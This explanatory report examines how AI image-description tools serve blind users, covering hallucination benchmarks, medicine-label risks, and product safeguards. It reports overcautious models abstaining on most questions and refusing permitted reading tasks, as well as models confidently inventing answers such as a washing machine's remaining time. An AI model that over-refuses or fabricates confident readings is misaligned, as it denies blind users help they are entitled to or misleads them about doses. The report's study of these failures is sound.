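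A system's candidate answers can show that a question has no single right answer. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini whether some clothes matched, it said not really. When they asked whether the same clothes went well together, it called them "a fairly standard casual combination". Hearing both opinions would help a user choose an outfit more than a confident yes or no would.

If a system reads a medicine label as "either 100 or 200 mg", the user can tell that it is unsure of the first digit but not of the drug's name. It would be dangerous for her to take this as permission to choose between the two, so the system should also say what to do next. The right next step depends on why the system is unsure, as these possible replies show.

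| Reason for not answering | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| The print is blurred | This is celecoxib, but the strength is blurred. It could be 100 or 200 mg. Move the phone back a little and take another photo. |
| The print is outside the picture | This is celecoxib. The strength is not in the picture. Turn the box over and try again. |
| The print looks clear, but repeated readings differ | This is celecoxib, but I get different strengths each time. Please check with a pharmacist. |
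| A rule forbids an answer | I'm not allowed to identify people. Another photo will not change that. |

The last reply spares the user pointless retakes. Giving the drug's name in the others preserves the part of the answer that is reliable.

In an interview about tests of 13 freely available models, Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen said he wants tools to voice their doubts early enough for users to act on them (Hildebrandt, 2026, *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*). If a warning comes at the end of a long description, the user may already have picked up the medicine box. The tool should therefore state any doubt about the dose before the dose itself or in the same sentence.

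### When refusing does harm

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues, in reply to Kalai and colleagues, that users would not tolerate a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. This objection is stronger against a single strict confidence threshold for every question than against thresholds that depend on the task. Declining 30% of questions about medication doses might be prudent, but declining that many about socks would annoy users.

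An overly cautious system can also withhold many right answers. When Moon's models had to answer, they were right on 35% to 61% of the questions. When Moon let them abstain at a 75% threshold, they did so on an average of 91%, so they withheld right answers to at least a quarter of the questions. *Honesty over Accuracy* recommends that future training penalise unnecessary abstention where appropriate.

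Some systems refuse because of a rule, however clear the picture is. The case for such rules is strongest for faces, because the person in the photograph may not have consented and an app that named strangers could help a stalker find someone. But a blind person who asks about an expression is seeking information that a sighted person at the same table can already see. A rule against naming strangers addresses most of the danger. Banning descriptions of any face would also prevent a blind mother from finding out whether her child looks happy in a photograph.

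Refusing to read a letter in order to protect privacy can leave the user with less of it. By the time the app refuses, the photograph has often already gone to the company that runs the model, and the user then has to show the letter to someone else. There are still reasons to refuse, since an app cannot be sure that a letter belongs to the person holding it, and a developer may reasonably want to keep financial details out of its systems. The app in the diary study applied its rule so inconsistently that users could not rely on it for either privacy or access.

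Medical text is the hardest case because both a wrong answer and a refusal can injure someone. Refusing to read any medical text makes sense if the user will call a pharmacist instead. If she will choose a box by its feel, the tool should read the label whenever it is more likely to be right than she is, and tell her how unsure it is. Developers cannot know which she will do, so there is a case for ending every such refusal with a way to reach a person who can see the box. A tool can also decline to recommend a dose but still read the printed directions aloud when they are clear enough.

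## How accuracy for blind users is tested

Researchers usually compare vision-language models on a benchmark, a fixed set of pictures and questions with a rule for scoring the replies. The best-known hallucination benchmarks cover everyday objects in ordinary photographs, mostly taken by sighted people, so a model can score well on them and still misidentify a medicine.

### What the common measures count

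CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, counts objects that a caption mentions but the picture does not contain. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one absent object / all captions

One model captioned a photograph "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". One of the three objects named, the bench, was not in the photograph, so the caption's CHAIRᵢ (the share of named objects that are absent) was 0.33. The software that calculates CHAIRᵢ checks for only 80 types of object, such as people, dogs and dining tables.

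POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, replaces captions with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues made half the questions about objects that were in the picture. For the other half, they chose absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from those that often appear alongside something in the picture. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the usual set-up, which has 27,000 questions about pictures from three collections.

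POPE is good at exposing models that answer yes to almost everything. When the absent objects were chosen at random, an early model called mPLUG-Owl answered yes to 96% of the questions. It correctly answered yes for 99.5% of the objects that were present, but its overall accuracy was only 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Caption-similarity scores measure how closely a model's caption matches captions that people wrote for the same picture. A caption that mentions something not in the picture can score higher than a correct one. The caption that falsely mentioned a bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, one such measure, while the correct caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", scored 0.54. The false caption also scored higher on a second measure, SPICE, but slightly lower on a third, METEOR.

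The same thing can happen with a medicine. Suppose a person captions a photograph "A white and blue box of celecoxib on a wooden table". One model gives the same caption but replaces celecoxib with citalopram, an antidepressant. Another gives only the name celecoxib and the drug's strength. In the table, word overlap is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both captions.

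| Model's caption | Right medicine? | Word overlap | Absent objects under CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A white and blue box of citalopram on a wooden table | No | 91% | None |
| Celecoxib 100 mg capsules | Yes | 13% | None |

The dangerous caption scores about seven times as high as the useful one. CHAIR does not distinguish the two captions because medicines are not among the 80 object types it checks, and a POPE question about the table would not distinguish them either. CIDEr gives more weight to rare words, so it would deduct more for the wrong drug than this simple count does, but it doesn't account for what the user will do with the information.

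Training a model to raise a captioning score such as CIDEr can make it hallucinate more. When Rohrbach and colleagues compared two versions of a captioning model, the one trained to maximise CIDEr scored higher on it (117.2 versus 107.6), but more of its captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image (13.6% versus 8.4%).

CHAIR has a different weakness in that its scores depend heavily on the length of the description, so a tool can improve its score by leaving things out. Li, Du and colleagues asked models for either "a short caption" or "a brief description". With the second prompt, MiniGPT-4's average reply grew from 25 words to 116, and the share of replies that mentioned an absent object rose from 9.5% to 31.5%.

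Other scores, such as CLIPScore, compare a caption with the picture itself, so they need no human-written caption. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022) found, in experiments with blind and low-vision people, that these scores don't account for how context affects a description's usefulness. For example, "a white and blue box" may be enough to find a medicine packet on a table, but not to check the dose.

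*Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still measures hallucination with CHAIR, and *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats higher accuracy on POPE as a sign of fewer hallucinations. Both benchmarks are reasonable for testing whether a model invents objects, but they don't measure how often it misreads a label.

### VizWiz

VizWiz (2018) was the first large benchmark made from blind people's own photographs and spoken questions. A caption collection followed in 2020. *CANVAS* (2026) notes that models trained on conventional pictures did poorly on it.

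Ten people answered each VizWiz question. Under the usual scoring rule, a model's answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten gave it, and partial marks if one or two did. This works well when several answers are acceptable, as with colour names. It is less suitable for a dose, because if seven people read a blurred label as 100 mg and three as 200 mg, both answers get full marks.

Old public benchmarks also tend to end up in training data. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou et al., 2025) found that the two models with the highest VizWiz scores, PaliGemma (75.6%) and MiniCPM-V 2.6 (72.2%), had both trained on VizWiz questions. When the researchers translated 500 questions into 34 languages, these scores fell to 16.9% and 30.7%, partly because the models often replied in English. Two models also answered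 "blanket" for a blank CD, repeating a mistake in the answer key that they had probably memorised.

### The Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt evaluation

Karamolegkou and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh began with a survey instead of an existing benchmark. Team member Anders Søgaard told Hildebrandt that standard tests mostly use clear pictures and short questions with obvious answers. The team developed its questionnaire with blind and visually impaired people over two rounds, then surveyed 106 people. Of these, 87% used AI as a visual assistant or would use it that way. Inaccuracy was a major complaint, and respondents often said they struggled to verify the AI's answers.

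The researchers turned the responses into five subtests, covering captions, questions about photographs, braille, objects in video and questions about video. They selected 13 models that anyone can download, each with at most 11 billion parameters, but did not run every model on every subtest. The table gives the range of scores on each subtest. All scores are out of 100, but the measures differ, so only scores within a row are comparable.

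| Task | Material | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption a photograph | 500 VizWiz pictures | 70.9 | 81.0 |
| Caption a photograph with cultural content | 324 VizWiz pictures | 47.4 | 76.9 |
| Answer a question in English | VizWiz pictures and questions | 40.2 | 75.6 |
| Answer a question in another language | 500 translated VizWiz questions | 16.9 | 44.9 |
| Transcribe braille | Computer-generated images of sentences | 2.0 | 73.8 |
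| Name an everyday object | 880 video clips by blind and low-vision people | 52.2 | 69.8 |
| Name an assistive device | 156 video clips by blind and low-vision people | 20.8 | 44.2 |
| Describe an object in a video | 98 videos by blind and low-vision people | 56.0 | 78.2 |
| Say where an object is | The same 98 videos | 46.3 | 64.1 |
| Recognise that a video cannot answer the question | The same 98 videos | 7.7 | 17.7 |

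The models did worst on questions where the correct answer was that there was not enough information. One model answered "Amazon" when asked what was written on a parcel, although the video did not contain that information. LLaVA-Video described objects best but did worst on these questions, so a ranking based on descriptions alone would have put it first.

These questions were marked strictly. Under the guidelines in an earlier version of the paper by Karamolegkou and colleagues, "not enough information" was the only right answer even when the question was whether an object was there, although a plain "no" would often serve a user just as well. This probably lowered the scores somewhat, but it does not explain most of the failures, because the models consistently gave concrete answers. Telling the models to admit uncertainty helped some a little, while others began to decline questions they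 could have answered.

The scores overstated the quality of the captions. Qwen2-VL scored 76.9 on pictures with cultural content, slightly higher than on ordinary ones, but when the researchers read a sample of its captions, they found 31% were accurate but generic. One model described a South Korean 500-won coin as "an elegant coin featuring a bird in flight" and left out its value.

Seven of the eight models tested scored below 10 on reading braille, and only Qwen2-VL did well. But one of the seven, Llama 3.2, rose from 8.5 to about 86 after extra training, so it could learn braille but had lacked examples.

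These are small models from 2024 and early 2025, and the results do not give error rates for Be My AI or other apps that use larger models.

### VIABench

*VIABench*, from July 2026, covers larger models and moving scenes. It contains 47 hours of video with 14,526 annotations. The researchers found 530 videos that visually impaired people had posted on sites such as YouTube and Bilibili. Trained annotators also filmed 231 staged videos, because public footage rarely showed someone following step-by-step help.

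The test has three tasks. In the reminder task, the model has to warn of steps, obstacles and other events without being asked. In the question task, it answers using only what the camera has shown so far. In the interaction task, it gives a series of instructions towards a goal, such as pointing the camera at a display.

A reminder earns credit only if it comes within the right stretch of video, and GPT-5 then rates its wording from 0 to 1 against the correct warning. The score is:

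reminder score = sum of ratings for events detected in time / number of all events

InternVL3.5 8B, the best of the downloadable models, detects roughly 43% of the events and earns an average rating of roughly 0.44 for the ones it detects, which works out to a score of about 19 out of 100.

| Model | Reminders | Questions | Interaction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9 | 62.9 | 51.7 | 28.8 |
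| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.3 | 58.8 | 43.5 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 56.6 | 43.5 | 25.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 18.5 | 39.5 | 20.1 | 19.1 |

The overall score is much closer to the reminder score than to a simple average of the three scores, which would be 45.5 for GPT-5. The separate columns are more useful to anyone choosing a tool to answer questions. The averages also obscure some alarming results, such as scores of 6.0 for GPT-5 and 4.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on reminders about crosswalks.

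The reminder score does not penalize false alarms. A model that warned of steps every second would lose no points for the seconds without steps, although a walker would soon stop listening to it. LiveCC, a model designed for live commentary, spoke at the right time for 75.8% of events, mainly because it talked almost constantly. It still scored only 3.1 because most of what it said was irrelevant.

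The commercial models were also at a disadvantage because the researchers could not adapt them to process a whole video at once. The models had to judge from one frame at a time whether to give a reminder, so their reminder scores may understate how well they would do with a continuous view.

### Choosing the pictures and questions

A benchmark gives a realistic error rate only if its pictures resemble the ones users take. Footage filmed by blind people is the best source, although those who post videos online may be more practised with a camera than most blind people. An older collection of walking scenes used three-second clips from travel videos, which sighted people filmed and edited for sighted viewers.

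The most useful way for testers to handle flawed photographs is to keep them and report the results for them separately, since people differ in how many they take. At the failure rates Garg and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1, a user with flaws in half her photographs would fail to get a full, correct identification about 13% of the time, almost nine times the rate in a test on clean photographs alone.

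Staged scenes are still useful. Li, Zheng and colleagues chose a small controlled test for their work on navigation because failures on uncontrolled pictures can have many causes at once. Moving one chair and keeping everything else the same can show why a model fails, but not how often it will fail in a user's kitchen.

Tests with unanswerable questions should also include answerable ones, because otherwise a model that always declined would get full marks. The unanswerable questions also need careful checking. In one VIABench video, a blind person asks how long a washing machine has left, and the reference answer is to move the camera closer. GPT-5 replied that it could not read the display from that angle, while Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that 25 minutes remained. *VIABench* presents both as good replies because both models understood what the user wanted. But if the display was illegible,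 as the reference answer implies, Gemini invented the time.

Tests can easily leave out questions with false premises, because a sighted person writing questions about a picture can see what is in it. Another VIABench user, standing on fixed stairs, asked why the escalator was not moving. GPT-5 and Gemini answered that these were stairs, while two downloadable models answered that the escalator might be broken or suggested asking staff.

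Asking each question several times shows whether a model's answers are stable, but it adds less evidence about the error rate than the number of replies suggests. If a model gives the same wrong answer about one photograph 100 times, that is one hard photograph, not 100 separate failures. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula:

effective sample size = number of replies / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here *m* is the number of replies per photograph and *r* is the correlation between replies to the same photograph. With 100 photographs, ten replies each and a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 replies give about the same precision as 122 independent replies. A tester who wants a more precise error rate should therefore collect more photographs before adding repeats.

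### Who marks the answers

Human marking is slow, so many researchers have another model grade the answers. Karamolegkou and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rate the video answers on a three-point scale. This method allows for differences in wording, but a rating based on similarity could give partial credit for "200 mg" when the correct answer is "100 mg", because only one digit differs.

A model that marks answers may also favour some models' answers over others, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports. GPT-5 both marked the VIABench answers and came first. Bias could explain its four-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions, but its lead of more than 20 points over the downloadable models is harder to explain that way. Having people mark a sample of the same answers would help show whether bias affected the scores.

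Human raters differ too. In a small study, *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), blind and low-vision participants rated the instructions as less useful than sighted participants did. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) first collected blind and low-vision people's preferences, then used sighted people as stand-ins for them. This allows more ratings to be collected, but it risks missing anything the blind and low-vision group did not mention. *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (2025) found that participants did not consistently prefer GPT-4o's descriptions, and the paper called for measures based on such judgements.

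It makes sense to divide the work, because a sighted person can check whether the box says 100 mg, while a blind person is the better judge of whether the reply was short enough, came in a useful order and gave her something to act on.

Counting every error equally also hides how much harm each could do. Suppose two tools each answer 50 questions about shirt colours and 50 about medicine doses, and a wrong dose is 99 times as harmful as a wrong colour, the figure used earlier for the decision threshold.

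| Tool | Wrong colours | Wrong doses | Accuracy | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 90% | 10 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 98% | 198 |

Tool B is more accurate but does almost 20 times as much harm. The weights are a matter of judgement, so testers should publish the number of each kind of error as well as the weighted total. Readers can then apply their own weights.

### How many photographs are enough

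Serious errors may be rare, and a small test can easily miss them. If a tool's true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

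| Trials without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the 2024 test in which GPT-4o recognised all 20 medicine packages. Even if those packages were a fair sample, the true error rate could still be one package in seven.

Showing that a tool misreads fewer than one dose in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 dose readings without a mistake. With one error, the total needed rises to about 4,750, and with two, to about 6,300. Testers should set the number of trials in advance, because adding more until the result looks good invalidates the confidence level.

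A good tool can also fail such a test by chance. If its true error rate is one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 readings without an error. At one in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A larger test that permits a few errors is less likely to fail a good tool, but it costs more.

The trials must be independent and resemble real use. Photographing each of 30 boxes 100 times would give 3,000 pictures, but a model that reads those 30 products correctly might fail on others. Testing a model on soup tins also doesn't show how accurately it reads medicine labels.

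Existing photograph collections are too small to show that a model rarely misreads the strength of a medicine. Only about 122 of the VizWiz medicine photographs that Davis and colleagues examined were legible, and a model that read all of them correctly could still have an error rate as high as 2.4%. An adequate test would need thousands of new photographs from many blind people, with a record of each medicine's true strength. The photographs would have to be kept private so that they did not end up in training data.

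### What a benchmark leaves out

Most benchmarks score a single reply, but a blind person can take another photograph or ask someone for help. Suppose tool A gives answers for all 100 labels in a test and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Tool B gets 70 right and 2 wrong, and prompts the user to retake the photograph for the other 28. With the new photographs, it gets 22 right and 1 wrong, and it refers the last 5 labels to a sighted helper. A benchmark that counts right answers only in the first reply would rank tool A higher, by 80 to 70, even though tool B finishes with 92 right answers and 3 wrong ones.

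In VIABench's interaction task, the researchers gave the model the correct versions of all earlier replies before each turn, so even this task does not show how a mistake would affect the rest of a conversation. A tool that sent someone the wrong way at the first step would still start the second step from the right place, although a real user in a building would already be somewhere else.

Benchmarks can also leave out delay. A warning about steps can count as timely because it matches the right video frame, even if the user would have heard it after reaching them. With 32 video frames, Qwen2.5-VL 7B took about 4.6 seconds to reply and InternVL3.5 took 15.5. In one comparison, a fast method took 77 seconds to process a 53-second clip, and the usual method took 345.

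Field studies capture some of what benchmarks miss. In their diary study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recorded people's real follow-up questions, which a test of opening descriptions would have left out. Field studies can also record whether users notice a mistake and what they do next. Søgaard told Hildebrandt that the next studies need to be closer to real use, to find out whether a system prompts users to take a new photograph or choose another solution before they make a decision based on an error.

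But field studies are usually too small to measure rare errors. The diary study produced 118 answers about text, far short of the 3,000 readings needed for a one-in-1,000 standard. Researchers also often can't tell whether an answer is right unless they can see the object or a legible photograph of it. A benchmark can measure how often a tool misreads a dose, and a field study can show how many of those misreadings reach the patient.

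Results from either kind of study may not apply to the app on someone's phone. Researchers at Nanjing University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, not OpenAI or Google, produced the VIABench scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An app may use a different version of a model, shrink the photograph before sending it or add its own instructions, and any of these could change the error rate. The most relevant test would use the finished app, and the app's developer would need to repeat it whenever the model changed.

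## Safeguards in deployed products

Companies that offer AI description tools protect users mainly by warning them against relying on the tools for certain tasks and by providing other ways to get an answer, such as a video call to a sighted person. A warning is easy to add and can reach every user, but it cannot correct a description that gives the wrong medication dose.

### What companies tell users

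Be My Eyes has warned users about medicines since the first trials of Be My AI, when it told testers not to rely on the app to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), OpenAI's safety report on the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, describes those trials. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the app from March to early August 2023. By September, there were 16,000 testers, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Some testers complained that the model made basic errors with misleading confidence. One was told about a dish that was not on the menu. OpenAI reported that errors became rarer and less severe during the trial, but gave no figures.

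Be My Eyes gives much the same advice on these tasks today. Under its *Terms of Service*, users must not rely on Be My AI for anything critical to their health or safety, including identifying medicines, working out doses and checking for allergens. They also must not use Be My AI or the human volunteers for help crossing streets, because the company considers that a crossing has "too many variables" for either. The company adds that its services do not replace a white cane, a guide dog or a human guide.

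Google gives a narrower warning about Guided Vision, its live description mode. Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026) reports that Google says the mode is not a navigation aid, but suggests using it to read nutrition labels and appliance dials and to get an overview of an unfamiliar room. Ingredients are often printed beside the nutrition table, so a user who follows Google's suggestion could easily go on to check for allergens, which Be My Eyes warns against. Exploring a room is also hard to separate from navigating it.

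Aira encourages people to ask about medicines, but it directs them to its paid interpreters. In the company's 2024 customer survey, 54% of respondents used the service to read product labels and prescriptions. Aira says that its interpreters sign confidentiality agreements and that it complies with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Users of its AI feature can ask an interpreter to verify an answer at any time.

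Other products have built-in safeguards. Kaspersky's *How people with visual impairments can stay safe from cyberthreats* recommends Envision, Microsoft's Seeing AI and Google's Lookout for confidential documents because their live text reading runs on the phone. This keeps the documents private but does not make the reading more accurate. Meta's glasses can connect a wearer to a Be My Eyes volunteer, so she can ask a person if she doubts Meta's assistant.

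### Why people use the tools anyway

Warnings have not stopped people from using AI to read medicine labels. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 39 of 86 respondents said they would usually or almost always do so without human help. A clearer warning could help any who did not know about the risk, but people who know the risk and have nobody to ask need another way to read the label.

Advice to ask a person instead of an AI tool also doesn't help someone who uses the tool to keep strangers from learning what medicine she takes. Hanuschock and Silverman note that a significant majority of disabled people in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey considered privacy at least as important as the efficiency and independence that AI provides.

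The timing of a warning also matters, because people typically accept an app's terms when they install it, perhaps months before they photograph a medicine. In *Say It My Way*, the study of 11 blind people using Be My AI, one participant assumed that the app would report only what was on a package. She needed the warning when she heard the label.

Users must also work out what a warning covers. Be My Eyes states that its app is not a mobility aid. *Say It My Way* contrasts this statement with the conversations participants logged in daily life, about 35 of 363 of which were about finding objects or getting their bearings. The contrast is a little unfair, since looking for a television remote or a bottle of salad dressing isn't really travel. But a person who asks where the exit is might reasonably think of that as finding an object too, and assume the warning doesn't apply.

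Be My AI enforces some of its limits during conversations. Several participants asked for advice about medicines, and the app referred them to professionals. Referring someone who asks whether to take a medicine is easier to justify than refusing to read a medicine's printed strength, because a pharmacist can also consider the person's other medicines.

### Warnings that vary with the answer

According to Kaspersky, Be My AI ends every reply by suggesting that users check with a volunteer if they are unsure. This reminds them that help is available, but a suggestion attached to every reply cannot indicate which replies are wrong. Bayes' theorem shows why:

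odds of an error after a warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if wrong / chance of a warning if right)

A warning that appears on every reply doesn't change the odds that a particular reply is wrong. Suppose instead that an app misreads 10% of labels, and attaches a warning to 80% of its wrong readings and 10% of its right ones. A reading with a warning would then have a 47% chance of being wrong, and a reading without one only a 2.4% chance, so the user would know which labels to have someone else check.

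A review in the journal *Biomedical Engineering Letters* found that major commercial products lack cues showing how reliable each answer is. *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a news report of 5 December, adds that they lack hazard alerts that take priority over the tool's other functions. The review proposes a framework in which the help a device gives depends on the task.

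Of the two missing features, a cue for each answer is easier to add than a hazard alert. The cue needs only an error estimate that is better than chance, and researchers have already built several. A hazard alert has to work while the user is walking, when a false alarm can distract her and a late alert is useless. If the tool warns her about some obstacles, she may also conclude that the path is clear whenever it says nothing. A company that tells customers not to navigate with its product therefore has some reason to leave hazard alerts out, although people will walk with the product anyway.

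Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace such gaps to the way developers design AI assistants. After analysing 778 tasks from earlier research, they argue that most systems assume a user who can see, check answers easily and tolerate some trial and error. They conclude that neither larger models nor later changes to the interface will be enough on their own. Larger models have made descriptions more accurate, but they don't make the remaining errors easier for a blind person to detect.

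### The University of Maryland study of Be My AI

*Say It My Way* is the closest study of how these safeguards work in a commercial app. The researchers, most of them at the University of Maryland, presented it at a conference in April 2026, and press reports such as Mirchandani's brought it to a wider audience in October. Each participant completed five tasks in a laboratory, including finding an exit door and checking nutrition facts, then used Be My AI at home for ten days and discussed the results in an interview. The researchers collected 418 conversations.

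In a typical conversation at home, a participant entered 10 words and received 160, which take about 53 seconds to hear at 180 words a minute. This imbalance arose partly because users could not send a question with their first photograph and had to wait for a general description before asking what they wanted to know. Six of the 11 considered this a serious limitation. One participant, looking for her television remote, wanted the app to start by saying that the remote was not in the picture, so that she could move on to the next photograph.

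This design also affects safety, because every extra statement in a description is another chance for an error. A woman who wants the strength of her celecoxib first hears about the colour of the box and the table beneath it. If she could send her question with the photograph, the app could check at once whether the strength was visible.

The researchers sorted the 363 conversations from daily life into three groups.

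| Kind of conversation | Number | Typical rounds | Outcome reported by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 286 | 2 | Successful |
| Short to medium | 53 | 3 | Unsuccessful |
| Long | 24 | 10.5 | Mixed |

In the first row, 79% of the conversations were short and successful, but users decided what counted as a success. Someone who accepted a wrong reading of a microwave's control panel could have counted that conversation as successful. The unsuccessful conversations in the second row came from only five of the 11 participants. Many involved photographs that did not show what the user needed, such as the instructions on a razor's box.

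One participant suggested a simple safeguard against omissions. Be My AI kept leaving out sections of a long restaurant menu, and she thought it should have listed the section headings first and then asked which one she wanted. A list of headings would at least let a user know what to ask for, if the list itself were complete.

Participants themselves could also improve Be My AI's replies. One told the app that she was blind and could not see how the photograph was framed, and it began describing where things were in relation to nearby objects. But the app did not save such preferences between conversations, so users had to repeat them.

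The app's system for reporting errors was less useful. Users could report only the errors they noticed, and they could give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only at the end of a conversation. Some conversations ran to 21 turns, and a thumbs-down on a long conversation doesn't show the developer which answer was wrong. Positive feedback was also unreliable. In the laboratory, eight participants told the app that its descriptions were helpful or great, but one of them had failed to find the door, and some had not found the descriptions helpful enough.

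The study had only 11 participants, nine of them women, so it cannot establish how common these problems are among Be My AI's users. It covered versions 6.0 to 6.3 of the app, and the design may have changed since.

### Barcodes, tagged labels and depth sensors

A tool can avoid guessing by getting the answer from a source other than the model's reading of the picture. The table compares four such sources.

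| Source | Question it can answer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Product barcode | Which product is this, and in what strength? | The database may not include it |
| Radio tag on a medicine | What is this, and how should I take it? | The pharmacy must have attached a tag |
| Depth sensor | Is something solid ahead, and how far away? | It cannot identify the object |
| Sighted person | Almost anything visible | Delay, loss of privacy and human mistakes |

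Barcodes protect against misread digits in a way that ordinary print cannot. In the 13-digit barcode found on most packaged goods outside North America, the last digit is a check digit. Manufacturers choose it so that this total is a multiple of 10:

total = sum of digits in odd positions + 3 × sum of digits in even positions

For the number 5012345678900, the total is 30 + 3 × 20 = 90. If a scanner misreads the third digit, 1, as 2, the total becomes 91 and the scanner rejects the number. Any single wrong digit changes the total by an amount that is not a multiple of 10, so the check catches every such mistake. A printed dose has no check digit, and 100 mg and 200 mg are both real strengths. Each strength normally has its own barcode number, so a correct lookup would distinguish the two celecoxib boxes.

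The main weakness of a lookup is that the database may not include the product. One respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind's survey complained that apps sometimes could not identify packages from discount shops such as Save A Lot and Aldi. A failed lookup is safer than a wrong description because the user knows that she has no answer. She loses that protection if the app then switches to an AI description without telling her.

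Ordinary barcodes omit the expiry date, but most prescription medicine packages in the European Union and the United States also carry a square code that contains it. An app that decoded this code could give the date without reading print. However, American pharmacists often move tablets into pharmacy bottles, and the code stays on the original package.

Radio-tagged labels can help with those bottles. ScripTalk, made by the American company En-Vision America (no relation to Envision), uses a small tag that the pharmacist attaches to the container. The user holds the container near a reader or a phone and hears the medicine's name, strength and directions. This information comes from the pharmacy's records, so neither a blurred photo nor a model's prediction can change it. The tag will still be wrong if the pharmacist attaches it to the wrong bottle, and it doesn't help if the user moves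 the tablets to another container. It also doesn't cover painkillers bought at a supermarket.

For walking, a depth sensor provides evidence that does not depend on a language model. LiDAR, the type in some phones, times the return of its laser light:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

An app can check a model's descriptions against a phone sensor that measures distance by timing reflected light. If the model describes a barrier straight ahead but the sensor finds no surface there, the app can withhold the description or mark it as doubtful. If the sensor detects an obstacle that the model doesn't mention, the app can warn the user. Phone sensors have a range of only about five metres, which gives someone walking at 1.2 metres a second just over four seconds to respond. The sensor can also miss glass doors, because light passes through them, and a check for obstacles may miss steps leading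 down, because they are a missing surface rather than an object in the way.

Mobilio, the navigation app from Harvard SEAS, uses depth readings on phones that have LiDAR. Collisions dropped in its trial, but the trial compared complete apps, so it does not show how much of the drop came from the depth sensor.

### Handing the question to a volunteer

A sighted helper can answer more kinds of question than any of these devices can. Suppose the woman photographs a box of celecoxib and Be My AI tells her that the capsules are 200 mg. The reply ends with the usual suggestion to call a volunteer if she is unsure. By then, the photograph has gone to OpenAI's servers in the United States. According to Kaspersky, Be My Eyes keeps data from Be My AI for up to 30 days unless the user deletes it sooner, and its policy prohibits using the images to train AI models.

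She has to decide whether to call. She can't tell from the reply whether this reading is less reliable than others, so she has to rely on her own suspicion. If the number matches what she expected, she will probably take the capsule without calling.

If she does call, the app looks for a volunteer who speaks her language. Be My Eyes offers volunteers in 185 languages, free and at any hour. She may have to wait for someone to answer, and finding the right side of the box together takes more time. The volunteer can tell her to turn the box, move it away from the lamp or uncover the corner, and can see at once whether the instruction worked.

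The volunteer also sees everything else in front of the camera, perhaps including the user's name on a prescription label or a letter on the table. Be My Eyes may record the call, and Kaspersky reports that the company can keep the recording indefinitely unless the user asks for it to be deleted, which typically takes up to 30 days. To limit this exposure, the user can clear the table first and cover her name with a thumb. The changes listed in Be My Eyes' *Privacy Policy* (2026), which took effect on 1 September, concern the rules for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States.

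She should ask an open question, such as "What strength is printed on the front?" If she asks "It's 200 mg, isn't it?", a hurried volunteer may agree without looking closely, as a model might. Volunteers are untrained and can misread small print or mistake the number of capsules for the strength. Having the volunteer read the number one digit at a time, followed by its unit, helps prevent both mistakes.

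When users call a human volunteer only if they suspect an error, many errors go uncorrected. Suppose an app misreads 100 of 1,000 doses and volunteers misread 2% of labels (both rates are invented). In Hong and Kacorri's grocery test, blind participants caught 49% of the app's errors. If a user is equally good at suspecting wrong doses, she calls about 49 of the 100, and the volunteers misread about one of those. With the 51 she doesn't suspect, that leaves 52 wrong doses. Sending every dose to a volunteer would leave about 20 wrong but require 1,000 calls. An app that estimated its own chance of error could prompt her to call about only the doubtful doses, and would help most if it caught the errors she doesn't suspect.

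The volunteer service is also a poor fit for this question. Be My Eyes does not intend any of its services, including its volunteers, for medical use, so the reply ends by suggesting help that the company's own terms advise against for a dose. A pharmacist is a better choice when the pharmacy is open. Kaspersky, which sells security software, advises against asking random volunteers about suspicious websites because their knowledge and honesty are unknown, and recommends setting up a private group of family and friends in the app. If she used such a group for medicines, a relative would learn what she takes, and some people would rather ask a stranger they will never meet.

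### Nine behaviours for a visual assistant

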